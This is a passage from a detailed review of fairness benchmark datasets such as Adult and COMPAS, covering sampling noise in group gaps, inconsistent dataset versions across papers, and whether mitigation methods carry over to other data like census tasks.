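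Results also vary more when the test set is smaller. Over the 20 splits that Ferrara and colleagues used, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.2 percentage points on Adult, 0.9 on COMPAS and 2.3 on German Credit. Chance would produce roughly this much variation in test sets of about 16,300, 2,400 and 330 people. The gap between two groups varies more than overall accuracy because it is calculated from smaller subsets of the test set.

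In *A Comparative Study of Fairness-Enhancing Interventions in Machine Learning*, Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues (2019) ran a range of mitigation methods on repeated random splits of several benchmarks. They found the methods sensitive to the split and to how the data were prepared, and concluded that they may be more brittle than people had thought.

In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained many models on resampled versions of the same training data and measured how often two of the models gave a person the same prediction. If 60 of 100 models predict a new arrest for a defendant and 40 don't, two randomly chosen models give the same prediction only about half the time, and the defendant's prediction is close to a coin toss. Two models can have the same accuracy and the same gap while giving different predictions for many such people.

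Cooper and colleagues then combined the models and withheld a prediction where the models' predictions disagreed too much. Most of the benchmarks they tested looked close to fair after this, even without a mitigation method. This result seriously challenges papers that report a large gap from one trained model and then remove it. It doesn't settle how a court or lender should decide about people who receive no prediction. It also doesn't apply to the gap in the original COMPAS scores, which don't change from one training run to another.

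### When a small gap in training grows in testing

An in-processing method shrinks the gap on the training data, but the gap can be larger for new people. Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, tested this on COMPAS with gender as the protected attribute. They compared ordinary training with three methods that penalise unfairness, using training sets of different sizes. All four had a larger gap on the test data than on the training data, especially when the training set was small. Some of the fairness methods slightly reduced this difference, but others increased it, in some cases to twice its size under ordinary training.

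A method that closes the gap between groups in the training data may not close it in the test data, for a reason similar to ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorises accidents of its training data. For example, if the training set happens to contain a few women with unusually high predicted risk, a method can close the training gap by adjusting its predictions for just those women, which does not help with the women in the test set.

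Laakom and colleagues also derive a limit on how much the demographic parity difference can be expected to grow. One factor is how closely the finished model depends on the particular people it learned from. Another is the size of the groups, n₀ and n₁, which enters through

1/(n₀ + 2) + 1/(n₁ + 2)

With 1,000 training rows divided equally, this is 0.0040. With the 81% men and 19% women of COMPAS, it is 0.0064, so the limit is about 60% higher if nothing else changes. Adding more men to the training set would barely lower it, since the second term depends only on the number of women. The formula gives only an upper limit, but it fits the general pattern that the smaller group determines most of the uncertainty.

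A gap measured on the training data is no evidence that a method works, because the method was fitted to the people in that data. Researchers who use the test set to choose the strength of the penalty create a milder version of the same problem, because they pick the setting that happens to suit the people in that set. They usually avoid this by making such choices on a third, separate portion of the data.

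### What an improvement of one or two points is worth

Suppose a paper reports that a new method lowers the false positive gap on COMPAS from 6 to 4 percentage points, measured on a single test set containing 30% of the data. Each gap has a margin of error of nearly 6 points. The difference between the two gaps can be estimated more precisely, as shown above, but only if the two methods classify nearly everyone the same way. Without a confidence interval for that difference, the claim of an improvement has little support.

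Random error also tends to inflate gaps reported without a sign, because it can never push them below zero. If a model had the same true false positive rate, say 35%, for black and white defendants, its measured gap on a 30% test set would still average about 2.4 points in absolute value. The equalized odds difference takes the larger of two such gaps, so its average would be higher still. A method that reports a remaining gap of 2 points may therefore have no true gap left to correct, and a rival's gap of 1 point may be smaller only by chance.

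On Adult, the uncertainty of a measured gap depends on the metric. If a model predicts a high income for 25% of men and 8% of women, the demographic parity difference on a 30% test set has a margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points. If the model correctly identifies 60% of the high-income men and 50% of the high-income women, the equal opportunity difference has a margin of 4.7 points, because the test set contains only about 500 high-income women. A two-point change can therefore be convincing in the demographic parity difference but indistinguishable from sampling noise in the equal opportunity difference.

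Halving the margin of error takes four times as many people. Measuring the false positive gap of the COMPAS score to within one point would require about 72,000 defendants with the same makeup as the two-year file, ten times as many as it contains. If the true gap is 21 points, the interval would run from about 20 to 22. More data would not change the true gap, which results from the score, the base rates and the way police and courts produce the records.

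## Different versions under the same name

Two papers can both report a gap "on COMPAS" but measure it on different people, with different labels and inputs. The number of rows is the easiest difference to spot because most papers report it.

### Adult, from 48,842 rows to 10,000

Kher and colleagues and Angelozzi and Arcolezi both use Adult, but their row counts differ by more than a thousand. Three other papers use still other versions of Adult. Fabris, Esuli and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes*, use one to test ways of estimating a gap between groups without records of group membership. Lin and Booth (2026), in *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, train fair models, also without those records. *A Market for Accuracy* (2025) studies competing classifiers.

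| Rows | Paper | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| 48,842 | Kher and colleagues | Training and test files combined, nothing removed |
| 47,621 | Angelozzi and Arcolezi | Incomplete rows removed, apparently from the test file only |
| 45,222 | Fabris, Esuli and colleagues | All incomplete rows removed |
| 45,221 | Lin and Booth | One more row missing, no reason given |
| 10,000 | *A Market for Accuracy* | Artificial rows added, then a random sample |

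Angelozzi and Arcolezi write that they removed every row with a missing value, which should have left 45,222 rows rather than 47,621. The difference almost certainly comes from how their copy marks missing values. Of Adult's 48,842 rows, 2,399 in the training file and 1,221 in the test file are incomplete, and removing only the 1,221 leaves exactly 47,621. The original files mark a missing answer with a question mark. If a copy has blanks instead of question marks in the test file only, a command that deletes rows with blanks removes nothing from the training file. The 2,399 incomplete training rows then stay in the data, and the model treats "?" as another occupation or type of employer.

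The single row that Lin and Booth lack may have a similarly mundane cause. Adult's training file has no header row, so a program set to read one treats the first person's record as column names.

Dropping incomplete rows hardly changes the gap between men's and women's base rates, which is 19.5 percentage points with all 48,842 rows and 19.9 with the 45,222 complete ones. Balancing the labels widens it much more. *A Market for Accuracy* uses SMOTE, which creates artificial rows by interpolating between real ones, until half of the rows have label 1. If the artificial rows have the same mix of men and women as the real high-income rows, the base rate rises from 30% to 58% for men and from 11% to 28% for women. This widens the gap to 30 points, which is also the demographic parity difference of a model that makes no mistakes.

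### COMPAS, from 11,750 people to 4,020

COMPAS comes in more sizes because ProPublica published several files and researchers filter them differently. Four more papers help to show the range:

- Chen, Tang and Storer (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models*, test decision rules that language models have written.
- *Exploring Equality* (2025) tries out training objectives for different definitions of fairness.
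- *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* (2023) works with probabilities of group membership instead of recorded groups.
- *Equal Confusion Fairness* (2023) looks for differences between groups' whole confusion matrices.

| People | Paper | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| 11,750 | Lin and Booth | Probably ProPublica's unfiltered file (11,757), less seven people for no stated reason |
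| 11,001 | Chen and colleagues | Probably the two-year file, miscounted |
| 7,214 | *Exploring Equality* | Two-year file |
| 6,172 | *A Market for Accuracy* | Two-year file after ProPublica's filters |
| 6,128 | *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics* | Said to follow ProPublica, but 44 people fewer |
| 5,278 | Kher and colleagues; Fabris, Esuli and colleagues | ProPublica's filters, then black and white defendants only |
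| 5,050 | Angelozzi and Arcolezi | Black and white defendants only, with a further unexplained loss |
| 4,020 | *Equal Confusion Fairness* | Apparently ProPublica's file on violent recidivism (4,743), filtered |

Unlike the two-year file, the unfiltered file has no column for re-arrest within two years, only one for any new arrest before ProPublica stopped collecting records. A person with no new arrest therefore counts as not reoffending whether they were observed for 15 months or 39. Lin and Booth describe their label as recidivism "within a future period", which doesn't specify the length.

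No file that ProPublica published has the 11,001 people that Chen and colleagues report. They probably mistook the highest identification number in the two-year file, 11,001, for the total, although the numbering has gaps. Their count of 52 attributes also fits that file, which has 53 columns including the identification number. They then keep eight attributes and only the unique rows, 2,539 in all. This suits their test of whether a rule's output changes when they change a person's sex or race. It would be a poor basis for a demographic parity difference, because a profile shared by fifty defendants counts once.

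The version with 5,050 people is the hardest to trace. Angelozzi and Arcolezi say they kept only black and white defendants, kept seven columns, and dropped rows with missing values. These steps leave 6,150 people in the two-year file, because the seven columns have no missing values there. With ProPublica's filters, they leave 5,278. So Angelozzi and Arcolezi either started from another file or took a step they don't mention. They have published their code, so a reader can probably find out which.

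A paper may also analyse only part of the dataset whose size it reports. *Exploring Equality* reports 7,214 defendants but analyses only two of the races and concentrates on people aged 18 to 40.

The racial gap in the share of defendants whom the COMPAS score flags is almost the same in the two-year file (24.0 points) as among the 5,278 defendants left after filtering (24.5), so a reader interested in only that gap could ignore the filters.

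### Equal sizes, different labels

The two papers with 5,278 people have labels that don't match. Kher and colleagues report that 47.1% of their test data have label 1, and they split the file so that this share is the same in the training and test data. Fabris, Esuli and colleagues report that 49.8% of the defendants did not reoffend, so 50.2% did. The difference is 3.1 percentage points, or about 165 people.

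The discrepancy probably arose because Fabris, Esuli and colleagues used is_recid instead of two_year_recid as the label, which raises the base rate of the two-year file by three percentage points. The row count does not show which label was used.

Other papers use the COMPAS score, rather than re-arrest, as the outcome. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) does so because it studies whether race, sex and age influence the score. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* starts from the raw file of 60,789 scores and, for its classification tasks, gives label 1 to every score of 5 or more. Accuracy on that version measures how well a model reproduces the output of Northpointe's tool, not how well it predicts re-arrest.

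*A Market for Accuracy* uses a second version called COMPAS-Violent, in which 88.8% of the 6,172 people have the positive label. Violent re-arrests are rare, so the positive label must mean no violent re-arrest here. The paper's final dataset has 10,960 rows, which matches the total from adding rows until both labels are equally common. If the rows were added this way, they make up more than 40% of the final dataset.

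### Which columns the model receives

Even papers that include the same people differ in which fields they use as inputs. *tensorFM* (2026), which presents a method for modelling combinations of features, describes COMPAS as having 14 fields per record, while most fairness papers use about half as many.

| Paper | Reported number | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Fabris, Esuli and colleagues | 6 | Age, earlier crimes, three juvenile counts, charge degree |
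| Kher and colleagues | 7 | The same six and sex |
| Angelozzi and Arcolezi | 7 | Age, sex, race, earlier crimes, charge degree, COMPAS risk category, and the label |
| *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics* | 8 | Three versions of the COMPAS score, earlier crimes, age band, felony or not, days in jail, days between arrest and screening |
| *tensorFM* | 14 | Includes age, race, sex, criminal history, offence date and time in jail |

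The two papers that report seven columns have only four in common. The most important difference is whether the COMPAS score is one of the columns. Northpointe calculates the score partly from questionnaire answers that the public file lacks, so a model that receives it has information that other models don't. Such a model is also no longer an independent alternative to COMPAS. Part of any racial gap it shows may come from the score, and a mitigation method applied to it is partly correcting Northpointe's product.

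Kher and colleagues trained boosted decision trees with and without race as an input, and the demographic parity difference changed little. On COMPAS, it was 23.0 points with race and 22.2 without. On Adult, where they compared white people with everyone else, it was 9.9 with race and 9.5 without. The other columns evidently contain most of the same information.

The offence date in *tensorFM* could leak the label, whether it refers to a new offence or the original one. Only people with label 1 have a date for a new offence. The date of the original offence is usually close to the screening date, which reveals the label for everyone screened after ProPublica's cutoff.

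Papers report between 10 and 100 inputs for Adult, but much of that range comes from differences in encoding. Fabris, Esuli and colleagues have 84 because they turn each category into its own yes-or-no column, so marital status alone becomes seven columns. Angelozzi and Arcolezi keep one column per attribute and number the categories. Software usually numbers them alphabetically, which makes "Divorced" 0, "Never-married" 4 and "Widowed" 6. Decision trees work fairly well with such numbers, but a logistic regression can only model the chance of a high income as rising or falling steadily along this meaningless order.

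The versions also differ in their attributes. Angelozzi and Arcolezi drop capital gains and losses, although capital gains are part of the income that determines the label. Kher and colleagues keep them. Fabris, Esuli and colleagues drop the relationship column because it reveals many people's sex, while the other two papers keep it. Without that column, a model is less able to treat men and women differently, even before anyone applies a mitigation method.

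### How much papers document

Simson and colleagues measured how often a reader could reconstruct such choices. They counted each use of a dataset in a publication as one experiment, which gave 280 experiments from 142 publications. Of these experiments, 262 had a prediction task. For each experiment, they checked the paper, its appendices and any source code, and graded the information as sufficient, enough for an educated guess, or insufficient.

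The label was impossible to reconstruct in 41 of the 262 experiments (16%), and the protected attribute in 23 (9%). The features were unclear in about half of the experiments. In 98 there was too little information to reconstruct them, and in another 34 a reader had to guess. Source code was available for 108 of the 280 experiments (39%), even though Simson and colleagues searched the internet for it when a paper gave no link. They did not count code that implemented a new method but left out the experiments.

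Good documentation lets others notice mistakes, but it doesn't make a choice correct. Of 22 publications that used German Credit, 10 reported taking people's sex from a column that doesn't contain it. Readers can catch this error only because the authors reported which column they used.

A paper can also identify its data file without explaining how the data was preprocessed. Ferrara names the exact COMPAS file in a footnote but describes the preprocessing in the main text only as "standard data preprocessing", which could leave 7,214, 6,172 or 5,278 people in the dataset.

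### The Bank Marketing experiment

Simson and colleagues then tested whether such differences change which model looks best. They used Bank Marketing, the Portuguese bank's telephone-marketing data, where the task is to predict whether a customer accepted a long-term deposit. The nine publications that had used it differed in three respects:

- which of two files they used,
- whether the protected attribute was age, job or marital status,
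- where they divided age into two groups.

The nine publications produced seven distinct combinations, which Simson and colleagues call scenarios. In each scenario they trained the same 13 models, 12 from an automated machine-learning package plus a logistic regression, and averaged the results over ten random splits. They ranked the models once by F1 score and once by equalized odds difference. The F1 score measures predictive performance without regard to groups and is the harmonic mean of the positive predictive value and the true positive rate.

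To compare the rankings from two scenarios, they calculated Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6·Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. ρ is 1 when the rankings are identical and −1 when they are exactly reversed. Suppose four models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 in one scenario and 2, 4, 1, 3 in another. The squared differences are 1, 4, 4 and 1, which sum to 10, so ρ = 1 − 60/60 = 0, meaning that the first ranking doesn't help predict the second.

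Across pairs of scenarios, the average correlation was 0.75 for F1 and 0.04 for the equalized odds difference. In one run, the model that ranked second-fairest in one scenario ranked second-least fair in another. The rankings were also unstable when Simson and colleagues repeated the test with methods designed to improve fairness.

The contrast between 0.75 and 0.04 probably overstates the effect of careless processing. Switching the protected attribute from age to marital status changes the question, and there is no reason to expect the model that is fairest between age groups to also be fairest between married and single people. The F1 score doesn't involve the protected attribute, so it was bound to be steadier. Random error in the measured gaps also pushes correlations toward zero. However, every scenario used all the non-protected columns as features, which leaves out some of the variation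 between papers.

Papers on Adult and COMPAS differ in the same ways, in their source files, groups and features, so their fairness rankings could be unstable too. Simson and colleagues did not run this experiment on either dataset, so the size of the effect there is unknown. It could well be smaller than in Bank Marketing, because most COMPAS papers at least compare the same two racial groups, and label 1 is much more common in both datasets than in Bank Marketing, where only about 11% of customers accepted. But COMPAS has far fewer rows, which makes its gaps noisier, and COMPAS papers disagree about whether to include a feature as powerful as the COMPAS score.

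### What a paper needs to state

Simson and colleagues ask authors to document the dataset version, the processing, the predicted variable, the features and the protected attributes, and to publish the code that prepared the data even when the prepared data are available. *A Market for Accuracy* illustrates the reason, since it takes its COMPAS files ready-made from another group's 2020 paper, and a reader with a question about them has to go back to that group's work.

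For Adult and COMPAS, the cases above suggest a more specific list:

- the name of the source file, and where the authors got it
- the number of people left after each step that removes or adds rows
- the column that serves as the label, and which value is favourable
- every input column, including whether the model sees the protected attribute or the COMPAS score
- the groups in the comparison, with the size and base rate of each after processing

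Comparing base rates is the easiest way to check which version of a dataset a paper used. It would reveal a balanced version of Adult, or the use of is_recid in place of two_year_recid in COMPAS.

A COMPAS paper could give all these details in a few lines: "We use compas-scores-two-years.csv from ProPublica's repository (7,214 people). ProPublica's filters leave 6,172, and keeping only black and white defendants leaves 5,278. The label is two_year_recid, with 0 as the favourable value. The base rate of recidivism is 52% for the 3,175 black defendants and 39% for the 2,103 white defendants. The inputs are age, sex, priors_count, the three juvenile counts and c_charge_degree."

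With that information, another researcher can rebuild the same table and test a new method on it. If an older paper doesn't provide it, it is safer to rerun the older method on the new paper's version of the data than to copy the published figure.

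## Whether results carry over to other data, and what could replace the two datasets

External validity is how far a result found on one dataset holds on other data or in practice. Two researchers who test a method on the same version of Adult and get the same result still don't know whether it would work on hospital records or loan applications. A paper that tests a general-purpose mitigation method only on Adult and COMPAS assumes that its results have external validity.

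The assumption that results carry over can be strong or weak. A strong version is that a method will remove about as much of the gap on other data, with about the same loss of accuracy. A weaker version is that the method that does best on Adult and COMPAS will also do best on other data. The weakest is that the method will reduce the gap there at all.

### Seven methods on 136 combinations

In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption on a large scale. They built FairGround, a corpus of 44 tabular datasets with software that downloads and prepares each one in the same way. The corpus has 136 scenarios, each combining a dataset with a choice of protected attribute, so Adult with race and Adult with sex are two scenarios.

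On each of the 136 scenarios, they trained a plain logistic regression and applied seven mitigation methods, repeating everything on five random splits, for a total of 136 × 8 × 5 = 5,440 models. Some methods accept only two groups, so the software merged the others. They then subtracted the plain model's score from each method's score. For example, if a method reduced the gap from 0.20 to 0.12, the difference is −0.08.

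Many of these differences were no larger than 0.01 in either direction, so the methods often had almost no effect. Adversarial debiasing, Zemel and colleagues' method and grid search reduction tended to rank well, but their ranks varied considerably between scenarios, and no method was consistently best. Zemel and colleagues' method sometimes failed to produce a usable model.

To find out what makes a method succeed, Simson and colleagues trained further models to predict each method's effect from properties of the dataset. The property that mattered for all seven methods was how well the other columns predict the protected attribute, as Adult's relationship column does by revealing the sex of every husband and wife. The difference in base rates was critical for some methods and negligible for others. For adversarial debiasing, the share of yes-or-no and whole-number columns was among the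 more useful predictors. This share has no obvious connection with fairness and may only reflect how the data were encoded.

The paper also shows what a researcher using only the usual datasets would have missed. The table gives the number of methods, out of seven, that had the smallest equalized odds difference at least once.

| Collection | Datasets | Methods that were best at least once |
|---|---|---|
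| Adult, COMPAS and German Credit | 3 | 4 |
| Most of those in AI Fairness 360 | 7 | 5 |
| Small FairGround collection with open licences | 5 | 6 |
| All of FairGround | 44 | 7 |

Three methods never came first on Adult, COMPAS or German Credit, although each came first on at least one of the corpus's 44 datasets. This is partly because three datasets offer fewer chances to come first than 44. But more methods came first at least once on a varied collection of five datasets than on the seven from the toolkit, so the choice of datasets seems to matter as well as their number.

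Simson and colleagues describe their experiments as illustrative rather than definitive, and some details of the paper should be read with caution. Their formula for the equalized odds difference covers only the gap in true positive rates, which is the equal opportunity difference. They describe the post-processing method as choosing a cut-off for each group, but label it "CalibratedEqOdds" in a table, which is the name of a different method.

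Research on image recognition suggests that rankings should carry over better than this. *Position* (2025), a paper on testing AI systems, summarises Moritz Hardt's argument that benchmarks are valuable because the ranking of models often holds on other datasets, even when their accuracy does not. When researchers recreated the test sets of two well-known image benchmarks, the models scored differently but kept their order. The paper adds that all the models must be trained on the same data. FairGround met this condition within each scenario, but the rankings still changed. One likely reason is that a fairness ranking depends on small differences between noisy gaps.

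### The same task in other states and years

FairGround's datasets differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell why a method works on one and fails on another. Ding and colleagues held the task fixed and changed only the place or the year. They used the American Community Survey, a large Census Bureau survey, to predict whether a person's income exceeds $50,000, and measured the demographic parity difference between white and black people.

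They first trained a separate model for each state and applied three mitigation methods to it. Zemel and colleagues' method reduced the gap by about 10 percentage points in some states and by almost nothing in others. Giving each group its own cut-off lowered accuracy by less than 1 point in some states and by close to 5 in others. A paper that used only one state would have reported a small or large loss of accuracy depending on the state.

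In the next experiment, they trained a model on data from one state (California, Texas, Indiana or New York) and tested it in the other 49. Accuracy and the gap could each rise or fall, and a model adjusted to have no gap in its training state often had one in other states.

Suppose, for example, that a model gives people high, middle or low scores. In one state, 30% of white people have a high score, and 30% of black people have a high or middle score. If the researcher predicts a high income for white people with high scores and for black people with high or middle scores, the rate is 30% for both groups. In a second state, 20% of white people have a high score, and 40% of black people have a high or middle score. The same cut-offs produce a gap of 20 percentage points in favour of black people there.

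Results were steadier over time. A model trained on national data from 2014 lost a little accuracy on each later year up to 2018, but its gap hardly changed, with or without mitigation. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to reuse a model for a few years. But the period is short and contains no recession, so it is weak evidence of whether a result from 1994 still holds.

Researchers also have to decide where to apply a method. Ding and colleagues compared one national model with the combined results of separate models for each state. Gaps are in percentage points.

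| | National: accuracy, gap | By state: accuracy, gap |
|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 81.7%, 17.7 | 82.8%, 16.9 |
| Zemel and colleagues' method | 78.7%, 16.6 | 79.4%, 14.0 |
| Separate cut-offs for each group | 79.2%, 0.3 | 80.2%, −0.6 |

Zemel and colleagues' method lowered accuracy by 3 points nationally and narrowed the gap by about 1 point. The method had done well on Adult, so this is a poor result on Adult's closest successor. The comparison isn't exact, because the original test compared men and women, and results depend heavily on a method's settings.

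### One method on seven sources of data

Narla applied one post-processing method, Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer, in eight evaluations. The method chooses cut-offs for each group so that their rates of positive predictions are similar. Two of the evaluations use the same law school data, so there are seven independent sources. The table gives the demographic parity difference before and after adjustment for two of the three model types.

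| Data | Groups compared | Logistic regression | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Race | 0.545 → 0.714 | 0.857 → 0.571 |
| Census income, 2018 | Race | 0.301 → 0.348 | 0.302 → 0.373 |
| Law school | Race | 0.329 → 0.011 | 0.351 → 0.030 |
| School mathematics | Sex | 0.212 → 0.010 | 0.237 → 0.215 |
| Medical survey | Race | 0.069 → 0.013 | 0.092 → 0.013 |
| Consumer loans | Income band | 0.018 → 0.019 | 0.024 → 0.018 |
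| Farm loans | Type of business | 0.005 → 0.016 | 0.009 → 0.031 |

The method reduced the gap in 9 of the 14 combinations of model and data where the gap started above 0.2, and increased it in 3 of the 4 where it started below 0.05. Narla suggests checking how large the gap is before trying to correct it.

COMPAS looks like a failure here, because the method made two of the three models worse. But the test set contains seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, and the metric compares the highest rate of any group with the lowest. The value 0.714 is five sevenths. Once Narla dropped the groups with fewer than 30 people, which removed 8 of the 1,235 defendants in the test set, all three models improved:

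| COMPAS model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.385 | 0.187 |
| Random forest | 0.202 | 0.163 |
| Boosted trees | 0.361 | 0.200 |

The census results reversed in the same way, and successes rose from 9 of 14 to 13 of 14. The last exception disappeared when Narla chose the cut-offs on people who were not in the model's training data. So the weakest form of the assumption holds up well for this method, which nearly always narrows a large gap. How much it narrows the gap varies widely. The gap almost vanished on the law school data, but at least 16 points remained on COMPAS.

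The warning about small gaps has less evidence behind it. All four cases come from the two loan datasets, and one of the three that got worse went from 0.018 to 0.019, a change far too small to distinguish from chance. The other two that got worse are farm loans, where the groups are types of business rather than types of people.

Sampling error is another, simpler explanation for the larger gap on the farm loans. The study set ThresholdOptimizer to maximise balanced accuracy, which gives the rarer label as much weight as the common one. With boosted trees, the share of loans it predicted to default rose from about 2% to between 16% and 19%. Sampling error is more than two and a half times as large for a rate of 17% as for a rate of 2%, so the measured gap could have grown even if the cut-offs were fair. Narla acknowledges that the study changed the objective and the constraint together.

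Closing a gap between groups can greatly change the predictions for everyone, as happened with consumer loans. Before the adjustment, the boosted trees predicted default for fewer than 4% of borrowers, but nearly three times as often in the lowest income band as in the highest. Afterwards, they predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every band, twice the actual default rate.

Other evidence favours adjusting cut-offs. Ding and colleagues conjectured that no method would beat it on their census tasks if the researcher starts with the most accurate ordinary model. Theory shows that choosing cut-offs for each group is the best way to meet a fairness constraint when a model already predicts about as well as the recorded information allows. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023), by André Cruz and Moritz Hardt, tested this by adjusting the single most accurate model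 to meet many limits on the gap between groups. The adjusted model matched or beat the other methods at every limit on every dataset in the study.

Hardt also helped invent the method and make the conjecture, so a test by another group would be useful. FairGround doesn't contradict the result. Its post-processing method had no special success, but it started from a logistic regression, which is often not the most accurate model available.

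### Census tasks in place of Adult

Ding and colleagues offer their census data as a replacement for Adult. Their software package, folktables, downloads responses to the American Community Survey and turns them into five prediction tasks. The table gives the national figures for 2018. The column "Constant" is the accuracy of always predicting the more common answer.

| Task: predict whether a person ... | People | Constant | Logistic regression | Boosted trees |
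|---|---|---|---|---|
| has an income above $50,000 | 1,664,500 | 63.1% | 77.1% | 79.7% |
| has public health insurance (low incomes, under 65) | 1,138,289 | 70.2% | 75.6% | 78.5% |
| lived at the same address a year ago (aged 18 to 35) | 620,937 | 73.6% | 73.7% | 75.7% |
| has a job | 3,236,107 | 56.7% | 74.3% | 78.5% |
| travels more than 20 minutes to work | 1,466,648 | 56.3% | 57.4% | 65.0% |

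Each task has one dataset per year for five years for each of the 50 states and Puerto Rico, or 255 in total. Participation in the survey is mandatory, so response rates are high. The income task has about 34 times as many rows as Adult, so the margin of error of a measured gap is roughly a sixth as large if the groups have similar proportions.

The income task also makes an income gap between men and women easier to interpret. According to Fairlearn, which distributes the 2018 data, the income column records each person's own total income. Adult's label apparently records a couple's joint income under one spouse's name.

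The default threshold is still $50,000, because Ding and colleagues wanted the task to serve as a direct substitute for Adult. Their own experiment had shown how strongly the threshold affects the results, so they let users choose another. Fairlearn supplies income as a number for the same reason. Prices rose by about 74% between 1993, the year of Adult's incomes, and 2018, so the equivalent threshold in 2018 would be roughly $87,000. In Adult, 24% of people have incomes above $50,000, compared with about 37% in the new task.

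This affects Ding and colleagues' comparison of the two periods. They trained boosted trees on their rebuilt version of Adult and on the 2018 data, and compared how often each model correctly classified high incomes.

| | 1994 survey | 2018 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.4% | 80.8% |
| True positive rate, white people | 58.0% | 66.5% |
| True positive rate, black people | 46.5% | 51.7% |
| Gap | 11.5 points | 14.8 points |

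They conclude that neither more data nor the passage of 24 years automatically reduces such gaps. That is true of these models, but the threshold between high and low incomes and the kind of income measured also changed, so the figures don't show that the gap would have grown on an unchanged task.

The new tasks keep some of Adult's weaknesses. They cover only the United States. One task predicts whether a person's commute exceeds 20 minutes, which, like whether their income exceeds $50,000, is not something anyone makes a decision about. In the address task, logistic regression is only 0.1 points better than a constant guess, so a mitigation method has very little accuracy to lose. All five tasks draw on the same respondents, so success on all of them is weaker evidence than success on five unrelated datasets.

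Different versions of the data are also already appearing, and a paper can call any of them "ACSIncome". Ding and colleagues report 1,664,500 people for the 2018 income task in one table and 1,599,229 in another, while Narla reports 1,589,032. Angelozzi and Arcolezi use only the 16,337 people in Utah and set the income threshold at the state's median, about $38,000.

### Choosing from a collection

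A different solution is to stop relying on any one dataset. Simson and colleagues provide ready-made collections of scenarios on which mitigation methods behave as differently as possible. Their algorithm works in these steps:

1. For each pair of scenarios, calculate the rank correlation between the methods' effects. A high correlation means that the two scenarios would lead to similar conclusions about the methods.
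2. Start with the scenario that has the lowest average correlation with all others.
3. Add the scenario that has the lowest average correlation with those already chosen, and remove the other scenarios from the same dataset.
4. Stop when the collection has the desired size, or when no remaining scenario has an average correlation below a limit.

With a limit of zero, the algorithm selects 22 scenarios, and Adult is not among them. It left Adult out because, when it stopped, the methods' effects on Adult were not, on average, opposite to their effects on the chosen scenarios. The exclusion doesn't reflect Adult's quality and, if anything, suggests that Adult is a fairly typical dataset.

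COMPAS appears three times because the corpus counts ProPublica's files as separate datasets. In all three, the protected attribute is age, once combined with sex. Methods that did well on these versions of COMPAS tended to do slightly worse than average on the scenarios already chosen, and vice versa. The selection provides no evidence about race, the attribute most COMPAS papers use.

Random error also lowers correlation, so the algorithm may favour small datasets on which the ranking of methods is mostly luck. The low-correlation criterion also ignores the quality of the labels. Seven of the 22 scenarios concern crime or policing, including police stops in New York and a Chicago police list of people at risk of involvement in violence. Much of the criticism of the COMPAS label probably applies to their labels too.

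The 44 datasets in the corpus come from only about 22 sources when versions of the same data are grouped together. Ten are versions of the folktables tasks, four of German Credit and four of Bank Marketing. Nearly 60% of the datasets come from the United States. Standard preparation can also leave mistakes in the data. The corpus lists Adult with 32,560 rows, one fewer than the training file, and the missing person was probably lost because the file has no header row.

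Fabris and colleagues recommend choosing data to suit the problem at hand instead of for general variety. They describe more than 200 datasets, sorted by field and by the kind of fairness question each can be used to study. A researcher who proposes a method for medical triage could look there for hospital records. Finding a suitable dataset this way takes more work than downloading Adult, and some of the datasets are not public.

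### Simulations with a known truth

In a simulation, the researcher writes the rules that produce the data and so knows things that no real dataset records. For instance, a simulated population can record both who committed a crime and whom the police arrested. A researcher can then train a model on arrests and measure its errors on crimes, which is impossible with COMPAS.

Several generators produce data with simulated biases. Joachim Baumann and colleagues published Bias on Demand in 2023, and Baumann's thesis, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), reprints the paper. The user chooses which biases the data has and how strong they are. *Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers* (Inácio, Kokkinogenis and colleagues, 2025) simulates individual loan applicants from two groups and lets the biases build up over the application process. *FairSelect*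 (2026) starts from a clinical task modelled on glaucoma treatment. One of its datasets has no dominant bias, and several others each isolate a single fault, such as an outcome that depends directly on group membership.

The objection to simulated data is that it contains only the problems its designer thought of. Real records have misspelt names, tax rules and missing test results, and a method may fail because of something no designer would have included. The designer also controls how hard the test is. Angelozzi and Arcolezi used simulated data from Bias on Demand alongside Adult, COMPAS and census data, and say they tried different settings until the fairness metrics were high. This is a reasonable way to check whether a method can handle strong bias, but it doesn't show how often such bias occurs in practice.

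A dataset built to contain the fault that a method removes tends to make the method look better than it is. The best protection is to use a simulation that someone else designed and to report every setting. But researchers could then start using that simulation out of habit too. Fabris and colleagues found that one artificial dataset from a 2017 paper had already appeared in seven articles, making it the tenth most used dataset in their survey.

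### The case for dropping COMPAS

Bao and colleagues argue that researchers should stop using COMPAS, and criminal justice data generally, as a generic example for new fairness methods. They argue this partly because the label is a poor measure of offending and because judges decide how to act on the scores. They also give two arguments that would apply even if the records were accurate.

A researcher who copies an earlier COMPAS experiment also copies its aim, which is to predict re-arrest as accurately as possible, and the values behind that aim. Bao and colleagues point out that this aim favours keeping people in jail, since a person in jail can hardly commit a crime outside, and gives no weight to rehabilitation or to the harm that detention does. It also assumes that better risk scores are a good way to reform the courts, which many people dispute. A researcher may share these views,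 but should adopt them deliberately rather than by copying an experiment.

The other concerns how computer science conferences choose papers. Bao and colleagues describe a cycle:

1. An influential paper uses a dataset, and follow-up papers repeat its experiment in order to compare results.
2. Reviewers come to expect the dataset. Leaving it out becomes "a dangerous gamble", because they may reject a paper that lacks the usual comparison.
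3. When reviewers ask for further experiments, authors often have less than a week to respond. Access to other criminal justice data can take months, so they use whatever they can download at once.
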